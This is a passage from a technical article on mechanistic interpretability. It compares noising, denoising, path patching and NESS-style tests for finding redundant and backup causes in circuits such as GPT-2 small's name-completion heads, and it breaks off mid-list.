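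Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the denoising effect as the part that flows through the component alone, and say the interaction effect inflates or deflates the noising effect. But a researcher could equally describe the denoising effect as the noising effect minus the interaction effect. Denoising holds the bypass in its corrupted state, which is only one of many possible backgrounds. The team found that ranking components by denoising also produces errors, and recommends studying the interaction effect as a clue to what a component does.

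It also proved a limit on the size of the interaction effect:

|interaction effect| ≤ (change in M) × (change in the bypass) × (greatest curvature of the later layers)

The two changes are the distances that the component's output and the bypass move between the clean and corrupted inputs. Curvature measures how far the later layers depart from a linear response over the range between the four runs. The interaction effect is zero if either change is zero or if the later layers respond linearly over that range. In tests on six attention heads, the average interaction effect grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the head's clean and patched activations.

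### When the rankings disagree

The team scored every attention head in several models by noising and by denoising, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name completion, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
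| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name completion, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name completion, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The corrupted prompts account for much of the difference. In the agreement task, they change one word from singular to plural or the reverse, so the activations change little. In the name-completion task on GPT-2 small, the correlation drops from 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two original names to 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. A researcher can therefore make noising and denoising agree by choosing a corrupted prompt very close to the clean one. However, some components then become hard to detect, because the prompts no longer differ in the information those components handle.

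Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the correct name to the output. Its denoising effect of 2.575 is the largest of the model's 144 heads, but its interaction effect is −2.281. Adding the two gives a noising effect of 0.294, which ranks 12th. Several backup heads also rank far lower by noising than by denoising.

Head 6 in layer 9 has a similar function and falls from rank 2 to rank 142. Its noising effect is −0.473, so corrupting it improves the model's answer. But when Wang and colleagues path patched its direct route to the output, the answer became much worse. The head behaves like P in BACKUP, except that the rest of the network apparently overcompensates for its loss.

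Denoising misses a different group of heads. Head 5 in layer 5 helps detect that a name has appeared twice. It ranks second by noising, with an effect of 1.082, but its denoising effect is only 0.020. No name is repeated in the corrupted prompt, so restoring this head alone has almost no effect, as with a single input to an AND gate.

These disagreements hardly appear in programs compiled with Tracr, one of the field's standard benchmarks. Tracr compiles human-written programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can grade discovery methods against it. It stores each program variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the contributions of a component and its bypass usually add together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs and found that the interaction effect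 was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs in 99 of them. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A discovery method could therefore score well on these programs and still miss both inputs of an OR.

### Patching several components at once

After scoring components individually, researchers usually patch groups of them to test a circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the noising effect of a group equals the sum of its members' individual effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For a pair, the cross-interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two individual effects. It is positive when the two components duplicate each other, so it has the opposite sign to the interaction effect for A1 in OR.

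In TWO-OF-THREE, each individual effect is 0, each of the three pairs has a cross-interaction of 1, and the full set has a cross-interaction of −2. These sum to 1, the effect of turning off all three inputs. The pair terms show that the inputs affect the output jointly, which the individual effects miss. But a group of 26 heads, the size of the name-completion circuit, has about 67 million subsets of two or more heads, each with its own cross-interaction.

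The team found a partial version of this duplication in GPT-2 small's early MLP layers, on the task of choosing a later year. Ablating one layer lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The cross-interaction is the 0.216 by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. The individual scores therefore understate the pair's importance, though either layer would pass a lenient threshold on its own.

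Cross-interactions can also be negative on a large scale. On the name-completion task, noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already noised. Those heads therefore push the model towards the right name when the circuit is intact and towards the wrong one when it is noised.

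## Redundant and backup components found in language models

Unlike the toy circuits, language models usually have only partial redundancy. When a researcher ablates a component, others make up for some of the loss, so the output changes less than it otherwise would. Most of the evidence concerns backup components, starting with those in the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small.

### How GPT-2 small picks the name

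Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a three-step procedure that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the remaining name. John appears twice in the example, so the answer is Mary.

The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output. Using path patching, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raise the correct name's score. These "name movers" attend mainly to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to. To check the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

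Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from John by passing on the identity and position of the repeated name. Nine heads, most of them earlier, detect the repetition. Two "negative name movers" in layers 10 and 11 lower the score of the name they attend to, which is usually the right one. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the penalty when the model is wrong.

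The remaining eight heads are the backups. The team knocked out all three name movers, repeated the path patching, and selected the eight heads with the strongest direct effect. In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

Measuring faithfulness did not reveal the backup heads. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Even the 26-head circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues used a greedy search to find groups of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Some of the model's redundancy on this task therefore lies outside the 26 heads.

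### Measuring the hand-off

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the backup heads compensate when name movers are removed. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, compared with the 5% drop Wang and colleagues found. The backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. This response grew as the team removed one, two and then three name movers, while randomly chosen heads did not respond.

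Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The ratio would be 1 if the effects were additive, and it has no finite value in the toy OR circuit, where both separate effects are 0. The name movers and backups fall between these extremes.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their normal outputs. This increased the loss by a further 0.57, to about 0.85, three times the loss under ordinary ablation. The backups' original contribution was also 0.57, but only by coincidence. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows holding the backups at their actual values, which makes the name movers' role much easier to see. Freezing the backups still does not account for everything. Their contribution had grown by 1.11, but preventing that growth increased the loss by only half as much, presumably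 because other components adjusted in turn.

### Preemption mixed with duplicative causation

Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption, but the fit is imperfect. In the toy circuit BACKUP, K is completely off during the clean run, whereas the backup name movers are already contributing 0.57, more than a fifth of the intact model's logit difference.

The backups resemble someone who is pushing lightly on a car at the edge of a mountain road and would push harder if a neighbour let go. The light push helps move the car, but the effort held in reserve does not. Likewise, the backups' 0.57 operates alongside the name movers' contribution, while the additional 1.11 they would contribute without the name movers is preempted. A NESS test can separate the two because it uses only values from the actual run.

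Whether the backups' 0.57 is redundant depends on how the researcher describes the effect. If the effect is a logit difference of exactly 2.57, the 0.57 was necessary. It was redundant if the effect is only that the logit for Mary was higher than the logit for John, because the name movers alone were enough to produce a difference above zero.

These figures are also averaged over many prompts and summed over eight dissimilar heads. On a particular prompt, one backup head may contribute strongly while another contributes nothing, so a researcher has to classify each head's role separately for each prompt.

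### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup components came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect*, from Google DeepMind, reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla trained without dropout, so dropout is not required, although it may still contribute in other models.

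"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers measured each layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer, then ablated the layer and measured the total effect. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. In most layers it was smaller. For example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. The researchers named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

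Part of the apparent repair came instead from some late MLP layers that lower the score of the model's preferred answer. They lower it less when an attention layer that supports the answer is missing. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to the score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, so the attention layer's net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the attention layer removes both changes, and the score falls by only 0.3. That looks like a 70% repair, although no component replaced the attention layer's contribution.

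Other attention layers and the MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, but their shares changed with depth. Replacement by other attention layers mattered more in early layers. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation was most predictable, nearly all of it came from the MLPs. The 70% figure therefore overstates how much of the model's behaviour is preemption.

The team asked whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the parts that compensate after its removal, and suggested using actual causality to answer this. The legal treatment of the poisoner and the gunman suggests that the layer is responsible, because a standby that never acted did not cause anything. In the damaged network, however, the compensating parts are causes of the output.

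### Repair without a replacement

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also happens outside narrow tasks. They ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

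Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer follows to compensate. The explanation is the final layer norm, which divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new scale S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

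Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer norm may account for about 30% of self-repair. This form of self-repair does not fit preemption well, because the components that compensate for the loss were already operating and their outputs have not changed.

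When Gong and colleagues fixed the layer norm scale at its clean value, about 80% of the growth in the backup name movers' ablation effects remained, so changes in the scale do not explain most of that growth.

Self-repair also varies greatly from token to token. The model may barely compensate for a head's ablation on one token and overcompensate on the next, so that the ablation improves the prediction. Rushing and Nanda found that small groups of MLP neurons account for much of the erasing, but the neurons involved differ between prompts. A head's average self-repair is therefore a poor guide to its role in any one output.

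Evidence for backups is weaker on other tasks than on name completion. Gong and colleagues tested, in 12 combinations of mechanism and prompt type, whether the heads that gained importance after a removal were the ones doing the repair. Gain in importance and repair were positively correlated in 11 of the 12, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Have researchers found merging fires?

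Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found only partial duplication in GPT-2 small's early MLP layers.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a model can have distinct circuits for the same task that, unlike backups, are all active in normal operation. They searched for a small set of edges that could complete the name with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The first search returned 1,158 edges and the second 1,289, with 96 in common. Each set alone produced the right name on every prompt. They found similarly distinct pairs for eight other benchmark tasks or variants.

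Removing either set from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The search had favoured sets whose removal has this effect. Most of the second set is still present after the first is removed, so either it cannot work without the 96 shared edges or the rest of the network interferes with it. In both cases, the two sets are not independent causes in the full model, unlike merging fires, either of which would have caused the damage alone.

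The shared edges may matter a great deal. Only 11 edges appeared in the results of all 20 searches, and those 11 alone completed the name correctly more than 90% of the time. The team then reduced them to a chain of three edges, running from the input through the first MLP and head 7 in layer 10 to the output. This chain was right 86.7% of the time.

That head appears to be one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score in a normal run. It may succeed alone because, without the inputs that normally direct its attention, it probably attends to the whole sentence and suppresses John more than Mary, since John appears twice. If so, the chain is sufficient in isolation through a process that did not occur in the clean run. Showing that a circuit can do a task with everything else zeroed does not show that it did the task, just as showing that a fire was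 large enough to burn a house does not show that it reached the house.

Cutting any one of this chain's three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. This matches the TWO-OF-THREE pattern, but a single cut should already break a chain. At 31% accuracy, the model also picks the wrong name more often than the right one, which lost information alone would not explain. The result is weak evidence for a real two-of-three mechanism until someone traces what the rest of the network does after each cut.

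Chen and colleagues' theory offers a more mundane explanation for the many circuits. If a decision depends on the sum of thousands of small contributions, many different subsets will add up to nearly the same total, and any total that exceeds the margin gives the same answer. Similarly, if any ten of the 20 people pushing the bus had been enough, two groups with no member in common would each have been sufficient, even though all 20 were pushing as a single crowd.

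### Counting circuits in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They found 3,209 such circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

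These numbers are not counts of independent causes, because the enumeration did not require circuits to be minimal. A working circuit with an irrelevant edge added could count as another circuit, so the number of minimal sufficient sets may be far smaller.

Méloux and colleagues also found that wider networks had many more valid explanations, whereas networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates. Spare capacity therefore seems to explain some of the ambiguity. Language models have far more components but also perform far more tasks, and the researchers caution that their results may not carry over to these models.

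### Many circuits, one mechanism

Different circuits may also be different partial descriptions of the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. After seeing a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C again, the model has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran the automated method ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

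The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found with one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands showed that the activations were interchangeable. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits, which suggests that ACDC selected arbitrarily among dispensable edges.

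The team checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the tests distinguished the two. The main result still applies only to edges between whole components, so two frequency bands could use different features inside the same head without the tests detecting it.

How researchers run a circuit also affects these comparisons. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit tested this way may seem sufficient only because it includes much of the rest of the model.

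Differences between circuits can also reflect the attribution method more than the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two attribution methods to the same tasks and models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task averaged 0.23. Circuits that a single method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

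Chen and colleagues' results fit this reading, since their 20 circuits also shared a small core that did most of the task. The main disagreement is over whether the core is essential. Chen and colleagues still found small circuits that worked when they excluded the three-edge chain and searched separately on prompts with each order of names. Different prompts may therefore rely on different routes, which a single circuit for the whole task would not show.

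### A behaviour with no strong backup

Some behaviours may have little redundancy of this kind. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a living noun like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a non-living one like "storm". They found a circuit for this choice in GPT-2 small and in three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

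Removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. The team then searched again with either these edges or the whole circuit removed, and found no strong backup in either case. Repeating the original search with different samples gave nearly the same circuits, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, whereas the circuits in the copying task shifted.

This is good evidence against a complete second route from input to output, but weaker evidence against duplication within the circuit. In three of the models the circuit contained 7–13% of all edges, enough to include both a component and its backup. The connection from the input to the first MLP also ranked near the top. If two later components do the same job using information from that MLP, cutting the connection disables both, just as removing a match would prevent both of the fires it was going to light.

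## A NESS test for circuits

Ablating one component at a time misses redundant causes, and running a circuit in isolation can credit it with effects it did not have in the full model. A NESS test for circuits is meant to avoid both errors. It counts a component as a cause if the component belongs to a set that is sufficient for the output but would not be sufficient without it.

No published circuit method appears to use the NESS test by name. Du and Chen relate their verdicts to it, but they trace commands among AI agents rather than signals inside a network. The closest method is in *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions*, a page on Mechanistic Validity, a website that catalogues tests for claims about circuits. The page uses Mackie's term INUS for a proposed test that would list every minimal sufficient set a component belongs to, but nobody has yet written a program to run it.

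### Defining the test

The test applies to one output on one prompt. Before running it, a researcher has to choose the components, the effect to be explained, the ablation values and a tolerance, and each choice can change the result.

The choice of components determines which redundancies are visible. If a researcher treats a block of layers containing both P and K as a single component of BACKUP, ablating that block turns Y off. The block is then an ordinary but-for cause, and the analysis no longer shows the redundancy between P and K.

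Whether a circuit is redundant depends on the effect and the tolerance. Without its cap, OR gives Y = 2 in the clean run. If the researcher accepts any output of at least 1, either input alone is enough. If they accept no drop, both inputs are necessary and the but-for test finds them.

The researcher needs ablation values that remove the effect when applied to every component. Otherwise the empty set is sufficient, and no component is necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) makes the same assumption for circuits with provable guarantees.

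With these choices fixed, the definitions are short:

- A set of components is sufficient if the effect still occurs, within the tolerance, when everything outside the set has its ablation value.
- A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is sufficient.
- A component is a cause if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

In OR, the minimal sufficient sets are A1 alone and A2 alone, so both inputs are causes. A component connected to nothing is not a cause, because a set that includes it is never minimal.

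Mechanistic Validity also proposes counting how many minimal sufficient sets contain each component, and treats a component found in only one as fragile and without a backup. OR is a counterexample because A1 belongs to only one minimal sufficient set, yet A2 can replace it completely. To test whether a component is replaceable, a researcher should look for a minimal sufficient set that leaves it out.

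### Frozen and recomputed components

Halpern's complaint that "sufficient" is undefined still partly applies, because the definitions above fix the values of the ablated components but not of the ones the researcher keeps. The kept components can all stay at their values from the clean run (the frozen reading), or the network can recalculate each of them from whatever inputs remain (the recomputed reading).

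The two readings give the same results on OR and TWO-OF-THREE, where no component depends on another, but different results on BACKUP. Suppose a researcher ablates P and keeps S and K. If the researcher freezes K at its clean value of 0, Y is 0. If the network recomputes K, K turns on because S is on and P is off, so Y is 1. Neither S nor K can turn Y on alone, because K depends on the signal from S, and S affects Y only through K.

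Under the frozen reading, the only minimal sufficient set is therefore P by itself. Under the recomputed reading, S and K together are also a minimal sufficient set, so all three components count as causes, even though K did nothing in the clean run.

The frozen reading identifies what produced this output, while the recomputed reading identifies what could sustain the behaviour, which is closer to what researchers want from a complete circuit. If a reported circuit for BACKUP contained only P, ablating P would break the circuit but not the full model. Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* similarly distinguishes belonging to a sufficient circuit from being the actual cause on a given input, but that test also has no working program yet.

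The choice matters for GPT-2 small's backup name movers, whose direct contribution roughly tripled when Gong and colleagues removed the main name movers. If the threshold fell between the contributions before and after the removal, the backups would reach it only when their contribution was recomputed.

The frozen reading also avoids the problem with Chen and colleagues' three-edge chain, which relies on a head that appears to work against the correct name in a normal run. Freezing that head at its normal output would preserve its negative contribution, so the head could not help make a set sufficient.

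However, the frozen reading finds only direct causes. Suppose P copies an earlier component, Q. Whether P is frozen at 1 or ablated, ablating Q doesn't change Y, so Q never counts as a cause of Y. To find Q, the researcher has to run the test again with P as the effect, then link the two results. Beckers builds chains of NESS causes in the same way, and both versions have the drawback that a chain can lead to an output that would have been the same without its first link.

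In a transformer, the first round of the frozen test can find heads in any layer, because every head adds its output to the residual stream. The researcher adds up the saved contributions of the kept components and the ablation values of the others, then applies the final layer norm. Heads that act only by influencing other heads appear in later rounds.

### Four levels of minimality

"Minimal" can also mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four levels, using a toy network of six components that feed an XOR. The output is 1 when an odd number of the components are 1. Given two inputs, x1 and x2, the components are:

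v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2

v6 = 0

Equal values cancel in an XOR, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x2 for every input when the components outside it are set to 0.

| Level | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
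| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The paper's example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal contains v1 to v5, but removing any one of the five breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal. The full set of six is a better example because removing v6 doesn't break it.

The NESS test needs subset-minimality. Local minimality is too weak, because the circuit of v1, v2 and v3 satisfies it even though v2 and v3 only cancel each other. Cardinal minimality is too strict, because it excludes every sufficient set larger than the smallest one. In Braham and van Hees's committee example, the first member can pass the motion alone, while the others need three votes between them. Under cardinal minimality, the first member's vote would be the sole cause.

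### Monotone criteria

A sufficiency criterion is monotone if adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Faithfulness is not monotone in the XOR network, because v1 is faithful alone but v1 and v2 together are not.

When the criterion is monotone, a locally minimal set is also subset-minimal. If no single component can be spared, then no group can be, because removing a group leaves even less. Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search is then enough to find a minimal sufficient set. The search starts with the whole network, tries removing each component once, and puts back any whose removal breaks the circuit. It returns only one such set, which depends on the order of removal. In OR, the search keeps whichever of A1 and A2 it tries to remove last.

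A stricter definition of sufficiency can make any criterion monotone. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), which studies the input features behind a prediction, calls a set "super sufficient" if it and every larger set containing it are sufficient. In the XOR network, v1 alone is not super sufficient, and the only minimal set that qualifies is v1 to v5. This removes the inconsistency but makes the circuit much larger.

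### Sufficient sets and blocking sets

A blocking set is a group of components whose joint ablation destroys the behaviour. Hadad and colleagues define it more strictly, as a group that shares at least one component with every sufficient set. They prove that the two definitions agree when the criterion is monotone, so a researcher can then check a blocking set with one joint ablation of the full model. The definitions disagree on the XOR network, where ablating v2 breaks the full model although v1 is still sufficient without it.

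A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares a member with every set in the collection. Under a monotone criterion, the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the blocking sets, and the minimal blocking sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets. A complete list of one kind is therefore enough to work out the other.

Hadad and colleagues prove this duality for the smallest circuits and the smallest blocking sets. The version covering all minimal sets comes from research that explains classifiers by their input features. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) restates it with an example in which features 2 and 3 together guarantee a prediction, but the prediction can change if either one varies. An AND gate follows this pattern, whereas with an OR gate either feature alone would guarantee the prediction, and both would have to vary for it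 to change.

Researchers in that field had already developed an equivalent of the NESS test for features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient explanation. In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) distinguish such features from those that belong to every minimal sufficient explanation. Under a monotone criterion, a component that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set is a NESS cause. A component that belongs to all of them is also a but-for cause, because ablating it leaves none of the sets intact.

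The duality also applies to individual features. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature is in some minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it is in some minimal contrastive explanation. A minimal contrastive explanation is a smallest group of features that can change the prediction when allowed to vary. A researcher can therefore look for causal components in the blocking sets instead of the minimal sufficient sets.

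Testing whether a whole circuit is sufficient or blocking does not identify which of its components are causes. The forum post *comparing across possible worlds* applies denoising and noising to entire subcircuits of a toy network, and several of them get perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. The complete network would also get perfect scores, even if it contained idle components. Separating the components that matter from the idle ones requires testing smaller sets.

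### The test as an ablation experiment

Listing every minimal sufficient set is impractical in a large network, but there is an equivalent test that uses only ablations. Under a monotone criterion, a component c is a cause exactly when there is some group T of other components such that:

- ablating T leaves the effect in place
- ablating T and c together destroys it

If T is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. Otherwise, it is the but-for test under the contingency that T is off, which makes c necessary. Section 27 of the third Restatement applies the same idea to redundant acts.

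For the first direction of the equivalence, suppose c belongs to a minimal sufficient set, and let T be everything outside that set. Ablating T leaves a sufficient set, so the effect survives. Ablating c as well leaves only part of the minimal set, which is not sufficient, so the effect disappears.

Now suppose a researcher has found a T that meets both conditions. The components outside T are then sufficient together, but not without c. The researcher can discard components from this group until a minimal sufficient set remains. This set must contain c. If it did not, the whole group without c would also be sufficient, because the criterion is monotone, but that group is known to be insufficient.

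The second half of this argument fails without monotonicity. In another example from Hadad and colleagues, three components all have the value x, for inputs between 0 and 1, and the network computes v1 − v2 + v3, which is also x. Ablating v2 doubles the output, so v2 passes the ablation test with an empty T. But v1 and v3 are each sufficient alone, and no minimal sufficient set contains v2, so v2 fails the other form of the test.

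T can be much smaller than "everything outside the set". It only has to disable every rival minimal sufficient set while leaving the one that contains c intact, and one component from each rival is enough. Du and Chen use this construction to prove that the NESS test and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition agree on monotone models.

In a monotone model, the size of the smallest T that works also determines c's degree of responsibility in Chockler and Halpern's sense. If that T has k members, the degree is 1/(k + 1). A researcher who finds any two-member T that works therefore knows that c's degree is at least 1/3.

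Proving that c is not a cause is harder than proving that it is, because a researcher has to rule out every possible T instead of finding one suitable T. Mueller proposed searching over groups of components, and this version of the test specifies what those searches would have to find.

The ablation test can be run under either reading. Under the recomputed reading, the researcher ablates T and c and lets the rest of the network respond. S then counts as a cause in BACKUP, because ablating P alone leaves Y on, since K can replace P, but ablating P and S together turns Y off. Under the frozen reading, the researcher holds every other component at its clean value. Ablating P then turns Y off, so P is a cause with an empty T. S is not a cause under any choice of T, because ablating S never changes the output while K is held at 0.

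### TWO-OF-THREE in full

With three components, there are only eight combinations to try.

| Kept | Ablated | Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | none | 1 | kept set is sufficient |
| A1, A2 | A3 | 1 | kept set is sufficient |
| A1, A3 | A2 | 1 | kept set is sufficient |
| A2, A3 | A1 | 1 | kept set is sufficient |
| A1 | A2, A3 | 0 | ablated set is blocking |
| A2 | A1, A3 | 0 | ablated set is blocking |
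| A3 | A1, A2 | 0 | ablated set is blocking |
| none | A1, A2, A3 | 0 | ablated set is blocking |

Four sets are sufficient, and the minimal ones are the three pairs. The same four sets are blocking, so the minimal blocking sets are also the three pairs. This fits the duality, because any two pairs share a component, so each pair hits all three pairs. No single component does. A1, for instance, misses the pair of A2 and A3.

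Every component belongs to a pair, so all three are causes. None belongs to all the pairs, so none is a but-for cause.

The ablation test gives the same result. For A1, T can be either A2 or A3. Ablating A3 alone, for example, leaves Y at 1, and ablating A1 as well turns Y off. T can't be empty, because A2 and A3 can turn Y on without A1. It also can't contain both A2 and A3, because ablating both already turns Y off.

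With one extra ablation, the test reaches the mixed cases in which A1 matters, which noising and denoising never cover.

### Sufficient at one setting or at every setting

Under zero or mean ablation, a set of components counts as sufficient if the effect occurs when the other components have one particular set of values. Beckers requires the effect to occur whatever values they have. In his switch example, E = (C and B) or (not C and A), suppose A, B and C are all on in the actual run. Zero ablation makes A sufficient alone, because E is on when A is on and C is off. But A does not meet Beckers's requirement, since E is off when C is on and B is off.

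Hadad and colleagues use an intermediate standard they call patching robustness. A circuit meets it if its output stays within the tolerance for every combination of values that the rest of the network could produce on any input in a chosen range. They test this with a verifier, a program that can prove a network's output stays within certain bounds across a continuous range of inputs.

Their experiments used image classifiers. The circuit components were neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for three other datasets. They searched for circuits with zero ablation and with mean ablation, then checked the results against the stricter standard. Depending on the dataset and ablation type, only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed. The circuits they built with the verifier all passed and were about the same size. For digits, they averaged 17 neurons, compared with 19 to 20 for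 the circuits found by ablation.

Many circuits that seem sufficient are therefore sufficient only for the ablation value the researcher chose. The percentages come from small vision models and may not carry over to language models, but there is no obvious reason why language models would be free of the problem. Repeating a test with several corrupted prompts would catch some of these cases, but would not prove that a circuit was robust.

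Requiring every setting also makes the frozen test monotone. If a set is sufficient whatever the other components do, fixing one of those components at its clean value only reduces the number of settings to check. Hadad and colleagues prove a similar result for patching robustness, provided the range of patched values covers the inputs being explained and the network can reach any mixture of values from different inputs.

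BACKUP does not meet the condition on mixtures, because some inputs turn P on and others turn K on, but no input turns on both. A researcher can test such mixtures anyway, as Beckers's definition requires, but the verdict then depends partly on states that never occur in an ordinary run.

In the XOR network, allowing all mixtures makes v1 to v5 the only minimal sufficient set, because changing any of them can flip the output. The circuit no longer appears redundant, although v1 could still do the task alone if the others were set to zero. The stricter standard gives stronger evidence of sufficiency when attributing a single output, but it can hide alternatives from a researcher looking for backups.

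### The verdicts side by side

For the three toy circuits, the NESS verdicts are the same under zero ablation as under the stricter standard, because turning the other components off is the least favourable setting for Y. The table lists the components that each test identifies as causes, or as parts of a cause, in the clean run. The path patching results are for the direct path from each component to Y.

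The frozen NESS test and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition identify the same components in all three circuits. The only difference is that the redundant inputs of OR and TWO-OF-THREE are joint causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition. In BACKUP, denoising includes S because it lets K respond when S turns on, whereas a NESS test holds K at its ablation value unless K is in the set being tested.

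| Test | OR | TWO-OF-THREE | BACKUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | none | none | none |
| Denoising | A1, A2 | none | P, S |
| Path patching | none | none | P |
| NESS, frozen | A1, A2 | A1, A2, A3 | P |
| NESS, recomputed | A1, A2 | A1, A2, A3 | P, S, K |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | A1 and A2 as a pair | each pair of inputs | P |

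## Methods that look for redundant causes without testing every subset

The NESS test counts a component as a cause if ablating some group T of other components leaves the effect dependent on that component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so each head has 2^143 possible groups T, too many to test. Noising tests only the empty group. Denoising comes close to testing the group of all other components, except that it lets later components react. Researchers have proposed several ways to test other groups or average over many, but each misses the causes that appear only under the groups it skips.

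### Sorting edges into gates

Noising finds the inputs of an AND and denoising finds the inputs of an OR, so a researcher can run both and compare the results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned this comparison into a rule. (They are a different team from the one that wrote "All Circuits Lead to Rome".) They look at edges that lead into the same receiver and distinguish three kinds of gate: AND, OR and ADDER. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, like the toy circuit OR without its cap. They run a discovery method once with noising and once with denoising, then sort the edges:

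- AND: edges that only noising finds
- OR: edges that only denoising finds
- ADDER: edges that both find

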